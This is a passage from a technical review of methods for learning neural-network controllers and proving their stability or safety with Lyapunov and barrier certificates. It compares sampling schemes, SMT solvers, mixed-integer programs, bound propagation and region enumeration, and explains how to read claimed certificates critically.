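- An input-convex network has non-negative weights between its hidden layers and uses convex, non-decreasing activation functions, which makes V convex in the state. A convex V has no false minimum, but all its sublevel sets are convex too, so it cannot trace a region of attraction that bends.
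- A Polyak-Łojasiewicz network satisfies ‖∇V‖² ≥ 2mV for some m > 0, so the gradient can only vanish where V is zero. Its sublevel sets may bend. The usual construction squares the length of an invertible map, and the training has to keep the amount by which this map stretches or squeezes the state within fixed limits.
- PolarNet sets V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is any smooth invertible map with Ψ(0) = 0. Each layer of Ψ leaves one part of the state alone, and scales and shifts the rest by amounts that depend on the part it left alone. One can always undo such a step, so Ψ is invertible whatever the weights are.

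Zhong and colleagues tested PolarNet inside an existing training method on a system with two state variables. With the original network for V, training produced a V with several minima, and the controller failed. With PolarNet, the controller stabilised the system over the whole region. They built this system to provoke the failure, so the test does not show how often false minima spoil training in practice. They also see no clear advantage in PolarNet when the controller is already fixed. As with the other designs, the learner must still satisfy the decrease condition.

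### Where to start and where to look

Gradient descent improves a controller in small steps and seldom turns random weights into a good controller. Chang and colleagues therefore start from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear rule that minimises the accumulated squares of the error and the command for a linear approximation of the dynamics. For the car on the cambered road, with equal weight on both squares, the rule is u ≈ −2.41x. It takes one line to compute, but it ignores the limit on the command and exceeds it once |x| passes 0.41. For nonlinear machines, the linear approximation is good only near the target. Li and colleagues argue that methods that start this way mostly refine a controller that already works, and so end up with small regions. They also say that finding a good starting controller for a new machine takes expert knowledge.

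Gradient ascent can also speed up the search for counterexamples. It starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, pulling it back if it leaves the region. This is far faster than a full proof attempt, so the learner can run it in every round and leave the verifier to the end. But a search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. The controller in the first section had a narrow spike near x = 0.605 that a grid of test states missed. With small enough steps, ascent reaches that spike from a start between 0.5 and 0.6, but from anywhere else outside the spike it moves away, toward either zero or the edge of the lane. About 5 per cent of random starts lead to the spike, so a search with hundreds of starts would almost certainly find this defect, though the odds can be much worse in twelve dimensions.

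Random sampling also yields little useful information when the region of attraction is small. For a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables, the region that Li and colleagues found filled less than 1 per cent of the box they were searching. Almost every random sample from such a box falls outside the region and doesn't help the learner keep the controller working inside it.

Li and colleagues choose samples with the help of a theorem by Zubov. It describes a function W that is 0 at the target, stays below 1 inside the region of attraction, and approaches 1 at the boundary. One such function adds up the distance from the target along the whole future path:

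W(x) = tanh( a ∫₀^∞ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt )

Here φ(t, x) is the state at time t on a path that starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. If the path never converges, the integral is infinite and W equals 1. For the car under u = −2x with its cut-offs, taking a = 1 and p = 2 gives W = 0.12 at x = 0.5, 0.78 at 0.9 and 0.997 at 0.99. The value of W shows that the region ends at x = 1, which the value of an ordinary Lyapunov function such as x² does not.

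Their training has two stages. In the first, the network V is trained to approximate W. Half of the samples come from states where V is currently below a threshold close to 1, and half from states where V is as near 1 as possible, so the samples always cover both sides of the estimated boundary. Simulating every path to its end would take too long, so they simulate for as little as 0.01 seconds and use V at the last state in place of the rest of the integral. From time to time, they enlarge the box to include the farthest states that converging paths reach. In the second stage, they use gradient ascent to find counterexamples and remove them through training with small corrections.

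Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method and tested it on the cart-pole. No run produced a working controller when they replaced Zubov sampling with random samples or when they skipped the first stage. The first stage alone produced controllers that always converged in simulation, but none passed a formal check. The full method produced controllers that passed the check in all five runs.

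Verification can be slow because these proofs concern continuous time, where V' contains products of gradients and dynamics that are hard to bound tightly. Systems with two state variables took 3 to 4 seconds to verify, and the cart-pole took 21 hours. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, with six variables, 58 hours of verification proved only that the system never leaves one particular sublevel set. As evidence that the six-variable systems converge, Li and colleagues relied on gradient ascent, which found no violation. That approach failed for a drone with twelve variables, so they simulated more than a million paths instead, all of which converged.

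### Training on the verifier's own bounds

A candidate can satisfy its conditions in every state and still take a lot of computation to verify. A verifier that uses bound propagation computes an upper limit on the violation over a whole box of states, and this limit may be positive even if no state in the box violates the conditions. The verifier then has to split the box, sometimes millions of times. Training on individual counterexamples lowers the violation but does little to tighten the limits.

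Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, minimise the upper limit directly, which they can do because its calculation is differentiable. Their method, CT-BaB, first divides the training region into boxes. After each pass through the data, it halves every box where it cannot yet prove the conditions, along the dimension that gives the lowest loss. A small extra loss term uses gradient ascent to remove obvious violations early. Another term rewards a large region of attraction, because otherwise V could meet the conditions by shrinking that region to almost nothing. The only setting they tune for each machine is the share of the training region that the region of attraction should fill, which avoids much of the trouble with weights.

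For the drone in a vertical plane, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million, of which 95.6 per cent needed no further splitting. The verifier started from these boxes and finished the proof in 49 seconds. Yang and colleagues had needed 1.1 hours for a region one-sixteenth as large. In a harder version, the controller has to estimate the drone's state from distance readings, which raises the number of variables to eight. CT-BaB cut verification time for this version from 8.9 hours to 0.8 and enlarged the region 164 times, though the region is still only about 0.1 per cent of the full box. When the verifier started from the undivided region instead of the boxes from training, it had not finished after 12 hours.

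Training for tight limits moves some of the computation from the verifier to the learner. For the six-variable drone, training time rose from 8 minutes to 1.5 hours, and total time rose from 1.24 hours to 1.51. With eight variables, total time fell from 9.0 hours to 2.8. Chaudhury and colleagues saw the same benefit in two controllers that drove a simulated vehicle along nearly identical paths. The one trained with a higher weight on tightness had much tighter computed limits.

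Li and colleagues ran their own method and both earlier methods five times each. The table gives the average volume of the region of attraction.

| System (state variables) | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB | Zubov sampling | Check on the Zubov result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor (2) | 217 | 306 | 1,169 | Formal proof |
| Cart-pole (4) | not tested | 0.93 (one run of five succeeded) | 306 | Formal proof |
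| Drone in a vertical plane (6) | 2.3 | 45 | 6.6 million | Gradient ascent found no violation |
| Drone in three dimensions (12) | not tested | not tested | 1.2 billion | Simulated paths only |

The largest gain, about 150,000 times on the six-variable drone, compares an unproved region with proved ones. The size of the search box also explains part of the gain. Shi and colleagues searched a fixed box with a volume of about 5,400 for this drone and 16 for the cart-pole, so their regions could not have been larger than that. The earlier methods also work in discrete time, which makes their conditions easier to verify. The cart-pole result is the most convincing because it has a formal proof and all five runs succeeded.

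### Language models as the learner

A learner can search without gradient descent. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the certificate as a formula, along with a controller if the task needs one. The program then splits the claim into separate conditions. It sends some to SMT solvers, which decide whether any numbers satisfy a formula, and others to Lean, which checks every step of a mathematical proof. A second language model writes the Lean proofs and repairs them when Lean reports an error. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the first model, which may propose up to five candidates.

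In one example, the state must never enter a disc around (2, 2). The model proposed the barrier function 1 − x₁² − x₂² and a formula for each of two control commands. SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions. The fourth contained a cosine over an unbounded region, and the only suitable solver stopped without an answer after 30 seconds. The Lean proof succeeded on the third attempt.

Cao and colleagues tested this on 105 systems, with these results:

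| Version | Systems proved, of 105 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81 |
| First candidate only, without feedback | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 57 |
| Lean only | 60 |

Feedback thus added 18 systems. Lean mattered most for dynamics that are not polynomial. When Cao and colleagues gave the 81 finished certificates to SMT solvers alone, the solvers proved all 41 of the polynomial ones but only 18 of the other 40. The language model's certificates passed for 40 of the 51 systems that at least one of five older methods could handle. Together, the older methods proved 19 of these by their own standards, and 11 when Cao and colleagues ruled out relaxed conditions, such as leaving out a ball around the target.

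The method succeeded on 66 of 80 systems from published papers and 8 of 14 newly constructed ones. The rate may be lower on the new systems because the model had seen solutions to the published problems in training, or because the new systems have more state variables. The controllers in these proofs are short formulas. For a trained network with thousands of weights, the decrease condition would contain the whole network, and neither the SMT solvers nor Lean had to check a condition that large in these tests.

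## How the verifier proves or refutes a candidate

A certificate's conditions must hold at infinitely many states, so a verifier cannot check them one by one. Most verifiers instead search for a state that violates a condition. Abate and colleagues use a solver to search the region, excluding the target, for a state where V ≤ 0 or V' ≥ 0. If the solver finds one, that state goes back to the learner as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, V is a Lyapunov function on that region.

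Gradient ascent can also find counterexamples, but it checks only individual states. To prove that none exist, a verifier must rule out whole sets of states in one calculation.

### Ruling out an interval

Suppose a machine with one state variable acts in steps, and its next state is 1.2x + u. With u = 0 it moves 20 per cent further from the target at every step. The controller is u = −x, built as a network from two ReLU units:

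u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The claim is that the candidate, V = |x|, decreases in every state from 0.5 to 1. A person can see at once that the next state is 0.2x, but a verifier has to derive this from the parts of the network.

The simplest method is to pass intervals through the formula. If x lies between 0.5 and 1, then 1.2x lies between 0.6 and 1.2, and u lies between −1 and −0.5. Adding the lower ends and then the upper ends puts the next state between −0.4 and 0.7. V could then be as low as 0.5 before the step and as high as 0.7 after it, so these bounds don't prove that V decreases. The upper bound of 0.7 is loose because it uses x = 1 in the first term and x = 0.5 in the second, although both terms refer to the same state.

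One remedy is to split the interval at 0.75:

- For x from 0.5 to 0.75, the next state lies between −0.15 and 0.4. V is at most 0.4 after the step and at least 0.5 before it.
- For x from 0.75 to 1, the next state lies between −0.1 and 0.45. V is at most 0.45 after the step and at least 0.75 before it.

Both halves pass, so the whole interval passes. The other remedy is to track how u depends on x. Between 0.5 and 1, the first ReLU outputs its input unchanged and the second outputs zero, so u is exactly −x and the next state is 0.2x. V falls by 0.8x, which is at least 0.4, so the verifier doesn't need to split the interval.

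The two remedies differ more as x approaches the target. With plain intervals, the verifier can prove the decrease on a piece from a to b only if a is greater than 0.6b. The pieces therefore shrink as they approach the target, and no finite number of them reaches zero. If the verifier keeps track of the dependence on x, a single piece covers everything from 1 down to any positive number.

### SMT solvers

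Abate and colleagues used the SMT solver Z3, which gives exact answers for polynomials. Another solver, dReal, also accepts sines, exponentials and the smooth activation functions of many neural networks.

dReal starts from a box of states and uses each part of the formula to cut away states that cannot satisfy it. In the worked example, a counterexample needs a V after the step at least as large as the V before it. Plain intervals limit V after the step to 0.7, so any counterexample has x ≤ 0.7. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the same interval calculation puts the next state between −0.1 and 0.34. V before the step is at least 0.5, so no candidate states remain and the proof is complete. If the cutting stalls, the solver splits the box and continues with the pieces.

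A solver that computes with rounded numbers cannot always distinguish zero from a slightly negative number. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines a guarantee that such a solver can still meet. The user sets a tolerance δ, and the solver reports either that no state satisfies the formula or that some state satisfies a weakened version in which the numbers may be off by up to δ. The first answer is a proof, but the second only warns that the original formula may be satisfiable. In the example, V changes by −0.8|x| per step, so with δ = 0.001 the solver may return any state with |x| ≤ 0.00125 as a counterexample, although V falls at all of these states except the target. Partly for this reason, engineers often exclude a small region around the target from the check.

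Gao and colleagues proved that such procedures exist for bounded problems with a wide range of functions, including solutions of differential equations. Edwards and colleagues point out that the false warnings can keep a learner-verifier loop running forever on a valid candidate but never cause the verifier to accept an invalid one. dReal can also write out a logical proof of its answer for another program to check, according to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014).

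A control-Lyapunov function is harder to verify, because a counterexample is now a state in which every allowed command fails. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, extended the tolerance method to problems of this exists-forall form. Edwards and colleagues expect such problems to scale poorly, so they have the learner guess a controller and then verify the closed loop. When the command enters the dynamics linearly, V' is linear in the command, so its lowest value lies at a corner of the set of allowed commands, and the verifier only has to try the corners. Li and colleagues use this for control barrier functions in their tutorial. For the car on the cambered road, the verifier tries u = −1 and u = 1. With m separately limited commands, there are 2ᵐ corners.

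SMT solvers slow down quickly as the number of variables and the complexity of the formula grow. Fossil, Edwards and colleagues' program, pairs a neural network learner with Z3 or dReal. They ran it ten times on each of 26 benchmarks, and the successful runs averaged under a minute on every benchmark. But the problems were small. The certificates had between 4 and 16 neurons per layer, nearly all the controllers were linear, and only one benchmark had more than three state variables. That benchmark had eight, with a linear barrier function as its certificate, and three of its ten runs failed.

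Verification can take most of the running time. On a Fossil benchmark with three state variables and three commands, the slowest run took 288 seconds, while learning never took more than 0.04 seconds. Abate and colleagues reported that verification took 33.1 of 33.3 seconds for one system with three variables. Very small coefficients, around 10⁻⁸, slow the solver, so Fossil rounds the network's weights before it starts the proof. The guarantee still holds because it applies to the rounded network.

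### Mixed-integer programming

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and each neuron is either on or off. Mixed-integer programming makes this choice explicit. For a ReLU with input z between l < 0 and h > 0 and output y, one adds a switch s that can only be 0 or 1, and requires

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ hs,  y ≤ z − l(1 − s)

With s = 1 these inequalities force y = z, and with s = 0 they force y = 0. If the dynamics and the certificate are also piecewise linear, finding the state in the region where the change in V is largest is a mixed-integer linear program, with linear constraints and some variables restricted to 0 or 1. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) recommends this form because standard software solves it to the global optimum. A negative maximum proves the condition. Otherwise the solver returns the worst counterexample in the region, which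 is more useful to the learner than an arbitrary one. In the worked example, the largest change in V between 0.5 and 1 is −0.4, at x = 0.5, so the condition holds on that interval.

The same program can also find the largest command a controller gives anywhere in a region. A network with n undecided neurons, which can be either on or off in that region, has up to 2ⁿ on/off settings. To avoid checking them all, the solver fixes some neurons as on or off, solves a linear problem to bound the result over the remaining settings, and discards branches that cannot change the answer. In the worst case, it still has to check a very large number of branches.

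Yang and colleagues object to the restriction to piecewise linear dynamics, which hardly any machine has. Even the lane-keeping car's equations contain sin θ, so an engineer would have to approximate the sine with line segments and prove a bound on the error.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

alpha-beta-CROWN does what the second remedy did in the worked example, for much larger formulas. It represents a condition such as V(x) − V(next state) > 0 as a graph of simple operations, from the state at one end to the final number at the other. For each operation it finds two linear functions that enclose the output. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives these enclosures:

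- A ReLU whose input stays on one side of zero is already linear, so its enclosure is exact. If the input z ranges from l < 0 to h > 0, the upper line is h(z − l)/(h − l), and the lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1.
- A sine lies between chords and tangents, depending on which way it curves over the range.
- A product of two variables lies between planes that one can write down from the ends of the two ranges.

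The program then works backward from the final number, replacing each operation with its upper or lower linear bound, depending on the sign of the coefficient in front of it. When it reaches the state, it has a linear function of the state that stays below the condition's value throughout the box. A linear function on a box is lowest at a corner, and if that lowest value is positive, the condition holds everywhere in the box. This pass takes about as much computation as computing a gradient.

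The tightness of the bounds depends on which ReLUs have kinks inside the box. If the worked example covers x from −0.5 to 1 instead of 0.5 to 1, both do. Even with the best choices of α, the verifier can then only bound the next state between 0.2x − 1/3 and 0.2x + 1/3, which is much looser than the exact value of 0.2x. Splitting the box at zero puts each ReLU on one side of its kink in both halves, so the bounds are exact again.

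Branch and bound automates the splitting. When a box fails its test, the program cuts it in two and tests both pieces, handling tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It can cut the longest side, but it often works better to cut the side with the largest product of width and steepness of the linear bound. The program can also leave the box whole and fix a neuron as on or off. However, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, the standard pass cannot use that restriction, so the bound may not improve.

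In the example, fixing the first ReLU as on and the second as off means x ≥ 0, and V then falls by 0.8x. The linear bound still covers the whole box, though, so it gives −0.4 at x = −0.5, a state the split has excluded. The program corrects this by subtracting βx from the decrease in V, where β ≥ 0 is the "beta" in its name. Since x is not negative on this branch, the subtraction cannot raise the decrease, so a lower bound on the result is still a valid lower bound on the decrease. With β = 0.8 the bound rises from −0.4 to 0, the true minimum on the branch.

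In practice, the verifier begins with a gradient search for counterexamples, because most bad candidates fail quickly. If it finds none, it tries to prove the candidate by computing bounds once, and splits the problem into smaller cases only if that fails. If time runs out before it reaches a verdict, it returns "unknown".

The program can handle any operation with a computable linear enclosure, including tanh, division and the trigonometric functions. For continuous time, it adds the steps that compute ∇V to the graph and encloses those too. It also accepts dReal scripts after a one-line change. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) used both programs to verify its Lyapunov functions.

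Yang and colleagues compared alpha-beta-CROWN with the mixed-integer verifier of Wu and colleagues (2023) on the same trained models. On a pendulum, the mixed-integer verifier was slightly faster, taking 7.8 seconds while alpha-beta-CROWN took 11.3, most of which was start-up time. On the cart-pole, which has four state variables, alpha-beta-CROWN took 129 seconds and the mixed-integer verifier took 448. On an aircraft with six state variables, they took 217 and 1,935 seconds respectively, with both checking only the parts of the box that the mixed-integer verifier covered.

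This method eventually needs too many boxes to be practical. Halving every side of a box gives 4 pieces with two state variables and 4,096 with twelve. The pieces also have to be small near the target, where V hardly falls, so Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts through the target. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) instead reduces the number of boxes by using a proved limit on how sharply a function can curve. With that limit, the function's value and slope at one point bound its values across the whole box, with an error that shrinks as the square of the box's width. This works only for smooth functions, which excludes ReLU networks, and it proves the condition only to a chosen accuracy.

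### From a sublevel set to a box

A convergence proof concerns a sublevel set of V, but alpha-beta-CROWN and mixed-integer solvers need a region with explicit limits, such as a box. Chang and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (2021) and Wu and colleagues therefore first proved that V falls everywhere in a box, and then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside it. The first step is stricter than necessary because it requires V to fall even in the corners of the box, where the system may be unable to recover and the final guarantee does not apply.

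Yang and colleagues made the check practical by rewriting the condition. For a level ρ, every state x in the box has to satisfy

(V drops by at least κV, and the next state is in the box) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

A state outside the sublevel set passes whatever the machine does there, but a state inside passes only if V drops and the next state stays in the box. The verifier computes bounds for both ways of passing, and it settles a piece of the box as soon as one of them holds throughout that piece. Pieces that cross the edge of the sublevel set may need further splits. The verifier proves each part of an "and" condition separately, so here it proves that V drops or the state is outside the set, and that the next state stays in the box or the current state is outside the set.

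The car on the cambered road illustrates this when it moves in steps of 0.1 seconds under u = −2x with the usual cut-offs, with V = x², κ = 0.01 and a box from −1.5 to 1.5. The two-step method fails because V rises beyond |x| = 1. The either-or condition fails for ρ = 1, because V falls by less than 1 per cent per step just inside |x| = 1, but it holds for ρ = 0.9. Yang and colleagues find the largest workable level by bisection, running the verifier again at each trial value. Here bisection would give about 0.907, which certifies every start with |x| below 0.952. An engineer could just as well shrink the box in one dimension, but with six variables, a box small enough for V to fall throughout may leave out most of the states that converge.

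When Yang and colleagues trained a controller for a drone in a vertical plane with the older condition, gradient search always found a counterexample, but with the new one they obtained a controller that passed verification. They also certified controllers that cannot see the full state. One balances a pendulum from its angle alone, with a torque limit of a third of the largest torque that gravity exerts, and its proof took 94 seconds. Another steers a drone using six distance readings, each capped at 5 metres. The caps rule out sum-of-squares methods, which need polynomials. A second network estimates the state, and V depends on both the true state and the estimation error, so each estimated variable adds another variable to the proof. The largest proof had eight variables, and Yang and colleagues name dimension as the remaining obstacle.

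In continuous time there is no next state to test, so the tutorial by Li and colleagues uses two conditions with two levels, c₁ < c₂:

1. At every state in the box, V' ≤ −κV, or V > c₂, or V < c₁.
2. At every state in the box, the motion does not point out of the box, or the state is not on a face of the box, or V > c₂.

The second condition stops paths from leaving the box through a face. Each face is a box with one coordinate fixed, so the verifier can check it like any other box. Together, the conditions show that every path starting in the larger sublevel set within the box enters the smaller one in finite time and stays there. Behavior inside the smaller set, around the target, needs a separate argument. The condition for a barrier function h has the same form, with every state in a box containing the safe set satisfying either h < 0 or h' ≥ −αh for a fixed α > 0.

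### Enumerating the regions of a ReLU certificate

In continuous time, bound propagation has to enclose the product of ∇V and the dynamics, both of which vary across the box. *Hyperlyve*, a program by Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, requires V to be a ReLU network, which divides the state space into flat-sided regions. Within each region, every neuron stays either on or off, so V is a linear function plus a constant and ∇V does not vary.

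The program finds all these regions and checks each one:

1. It starts in one region, crosses each side into the neighbouring region, and records the on-off pattern of the neurons so that it never treats a region twice. The first layer of the network makes large regions, and later layers subdivide each of them independently, so many processors can work at once.
2. It evaluates V at the corners of each region. A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner, so if V is zero at the target and positive at every other corner, it is positive everywhere else.
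3. It checks that V' is negative. ∇V is constant within the region, so only the dynamics need bounding. Hyperlyve does this with linear enclosures, which it tightens to fit the region's slanted sides, and with branch and bound where that is not enough.

When the car runs under u = −2x with |x| ≤ 0.5, the command never reaches its limit. On this range, V = |x| has two regions that meet at the target, x = 0. V is 0 at that corner and 0.5 at the outer corners, x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. In the right-hand region, V' = x' = −x, which is negative. By symmetry, V' is also negative in the left-hand region.

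When a check fails, the verifier returns a counterexample from every region with a violation. Counterexamples from across the box are more useful to the learner than a single one. For an early candidate on a system with three variables, the verifier found 221 counterexamples in about 12 seconds, while alpha-beta-CROWN stopped after finding its first in 2 seconds.

The stability proof allows nonlinear dynamics but assumes they are smooth, which is why the test controllers used tanh. ReLU controllers and steering commands clipped at their limits have kinks, so neither meets this assumption without modification.

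Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve's full loop of learning and proof with three other methods: Fossil, the Zubov-sampling method of Li and colleagues, and LyZNet, which also learns from Zubov's theorem but verifies with dReal. Every run had a one-hour limit. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, and the Zubov-sampling method also had a graphics processor. The table gives mean times in seconds for successful runs. For Zubov sampling, the first number is the time to estimate the region and the second is the proof time.

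| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Zubov sampling | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, both variables up to ±10 | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 258 + 152 | 8.3 |
| The same, first variable up to ±100 | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 |
| Pendulum with a network controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 395 + 200 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 269 + 156 | 43 |
| Two-link robot arm with a network controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | 366, no usable proof | 3,194 |
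| Epidemic model | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | not applicable | 7.0 |
| Epidemic model | 4 | 3.1 | timeout | not applicable | 6.3 |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 112 | not tried | not applicable | 10.3 |
| Epidemic model | 7 | 642 (4 of 5 runs) | not tried | not applicable | 13 |
| Epidemic model | 8 | timeout | not tried | not applicable | 30 |
| Epidemic model | 10 | timeout | not tried | not applicable | 77 |

The robot arm is the most relevant case for someone who already has a trained network. Its controller had four layers of 64 neurons, came from a different training method, and stayed fixed throughout. Hyperlyve found a certificate for it on a box extending π/8 in each direction, though this took most of the hour. The ten-variable result, for the epidemic model, is less impressive than it looks because that model has no controller and its certificate had only 107 regions, against 3,010 for the arm.

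The tools also proved somewhat different things. Fossil and Hyperlyve checked the conditions on a whole box, while the other two certified a region of attraction. Even if V decreases throughout a box, the box may not be a region of attraction, because trajectories can leave it. In the first row of the table, the dynamics are x₁' = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₂' = −x₂, so at the corner (10, 10) x₁ grows at a rate of 90 and the trajectory leaves the box immediately. This system still converges from every starting point, but in general the guarantee covers only sublevel sets of V that fit inside the box.

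A second experiment removed most of these differences by giving every verifier the same finished V. It compared Hyperlyve with alpha-beta-CROWN and VibeCheck, which placed first and second in the 2026 neural network verification competition. On the two- and three-variable systems from the first four rows of the table, all three finished within 33 seconds, and VibeCheck was faster than Hyperlyve on the Lorenz system, taking 8.4 seconds compared with 11.7. On the robot arm, Hyperlyve took 143 seconds and the other two ran out of time. They also ran out of time on the epidemic models with seven to ten variables, each of which Hyperlyve finished in little more than 3 seconds. All of these were ReLU certificates from Hyperlyve's own training loop, so the test provides little information about smooth certificates, which Hyperlyve cannot check.

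### Why some candidates will always be slow to check

Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking a ReLU certificate is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here that proof is a counterexample, which can be checked by evaluating V and V' at that state. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. If a verifier were fast on every candidate, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

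The two conditions are hard to check for different reasons. Positivity is hard because of the number of regions. The check is easy given a list of all their corners, but that list can be enormous. The decrease condition is hard to check even in a single region. Deciding whether a quadratic function reaches zero or more somewhere in a flat-sided region was already known to be NP-complete. Yarbrough and colleagues turn any such problem into a Lyapunov check by choosing a V whose slope is 1 along every coordinate axis and dividing the terms of the quadratic function among the components of the dynamics, so that V' equals the quadratic function.

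Typical cases are easier than the worst case. For networks with random weights, the expected number of regions grows roughly as mᵖ/p!, where m is the number of neurons and p the number of state variables. Doubling the neurons multiplies the regions by about 4 with two state variables and by about 256 with eight. Hyperlyve listed 6.4 million regions of an eight-input network with two layers of 256 neurons in under 16 minutes, while two other enumeration programs reached the one-hour limit. Checking that V decreases would also have required a branch-and-bound search in each region, and for general nonlinear dynamics no finite limit is known on how long such a search can take.

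## How to check a claimed certificate

A claimed certificate usually consists of a function V, a region, and a statement that a verifier accepted V on that region. Even if the statement is true, it may guarantee less than it seems to. A reader can often find the weak points without repeating the proof.

### The region left out around the target

Verifiers leave out a small region around the target because V barely falls there. The interval example from the previous section, with next state 1.2x + u, u = −x and V = |x|, shows how the number of pieces grows as this region shrinks. With plain intervals, a piece can pass only if its outer end is less than 5/3 times as far from the target as its inner end. Covering distances from 1 down to one hundredth therefore takes 10 pieces, and continuing down to one millionth brings the total to 28.

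In one dimension, checking 28 pieces takes little computation. If we place six copies of this system side by side and let V be the largest |x| among them, each piece becomes a shell around the target. A grid of boxes small enough to pass the check has 5⁶ − 3⁶ = 14,896 boxes per shell.

Current tools leave out regions of very different sizes. *Hyperlyve* gives a radius of 0.000001 for its own program, about 0.0001 for Fossil and about 0.01 for LyZNet. It gives about 0.1 for the Zubov-sampling method, but that figure is on a rescaled measure and so is not directly comparable.

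A tolerance can also hide the gap. In a code example from the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the verifier has to prove that V(next state) − 0.9V(x) is below 0.000001, rather than below zero. This guarantees that V decreases only where V(x) exceeds 0.00001. If V = x², the check doesn't guarantee a decrease within about 0.003 of the target.

Whether a radius is small depends on the units. If a car's state holds its offset in metres and its heading in radians, a radius of 0.1 leaves out offsets of up to ten centimetres and heading errors of up to almost 6 degrees. With a heading error that large, a car driving at 20 metres per second drifts sideways by 2 metres every second.

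The check does not constrain the controller inside the gap, the region around x = 0 that the verifier leaves out. Suppose a network steers the car on the cambered road with u = −2x + 0.01. Near the middle, the closed loop is x' = −x + 0.01, so the car settles at 0.01 instead of 0. V = x² decreases except when x is between 0 and 0.01. A verifier therefore accepts this V if it leaves out a radius of 0.02 but rejects it if the radius is 0.0001.

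A proof with a gap of radius ε around the target can still establish practical stability, in which paths end up near the target and stay there. They may move farther than ε from the target, because a path that enters the gap can leave it again. For the Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, V lies between ‖x‖²/8 and 2‖x‖², so V is at most 2ε² inside the gap, and every state where V is at most 2ε² lies within 4ε of the target. In continuous time, a path that enters the gap therefore stays within 4ε of the target. In discrete time, it can jump out of the gap in one step. If the target is an equilibrium and a step stretches distances by at most a factor L ≥ 1, the limit becomes 4Lε. Both bounds require the path to remain in the region where the proof holds.

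A reader can test the centre of the gap in seconds by giving the controller the target state and checking that its command holds the machine still. If the designer can still change the controller, they can subtract the network's output at the target and add the correct holding command, as Dai and colleagues do. The rest of the gap needs its own proof, for example one that uses a quadratic V for the linear approximation and bounds the approximation error. Without that proof, the paper should claim only practical stability and state how close to the target the system is proven to settle.

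### Paths that leave the proved region

Some certificates give a box in which V decreases along trajectories, but no level of V. *Hyperlyve* states its guarantee this way, although trajectories are only guaranteed to stay inside a sublevel set of V if that set fits within the box.

The difference is large when the sublevel sets of V are long and thin. For example, if V = x₁² + x₂²/100 on a box from −1 to 1 in both directions, V is only 0.01 at the middle of the top edge, so the largest sublevel set that fits covers 8 per cent of the box. A path from (0.9, 0.5), where V is about 0.81, could leave the box through the top edge at (0.7, 1), where V is 0.5, without V rising.

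In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli proved the Lyapunov decrease condition for a pendulum on a box with an area of 576, except in a small neighbourhood of the target. The certified sublevel sets covered 23 per cent of the box on average with Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks, 10 per cent with quadratic functions and 4 per cent with the least successful design. They define a certified region of attraction by convergence to the target, but because the proof excludes the neighbourhood around it, these sets only support practical stability.

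The repair is to find the highest level of V below which paths stay in the box. In continuous time, this is the lowest value of V on the edge of the box. For a ReLU certificate, that value occurs at a corner of one of its linear regions, and Hyperlyve already computes those corners. In discrete time, a path can jump over the edge, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli take the lowest value of V in a band around the box, wide enough to contain every state outside the box that a path can reach from it in one step. A path that starts in the box below this level cannot land in the band, because V would have to rise.

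They then enlarged the box ring by ring, proving the decrease in each new ring until a proof failed. This raised the average certified area for the Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks from 132 to 821 without retraining.

### Wrong verdicts and thin margins

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* compared 13 of them on benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. alpha-beta-CROWN gave one such answer, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding tool in two months, gave none. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, and a late bug in Agate produced invalid ones.

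Rounding makes some verdicts ambiguous. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and both could count as right. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers computed the network's output themselves. If that output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample did not count against a tool that had proved the property.

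In a benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control problems, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 34, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem received both verdicts, yet no tool lost points. A certificate for such a problem has too small a margin to rely on.

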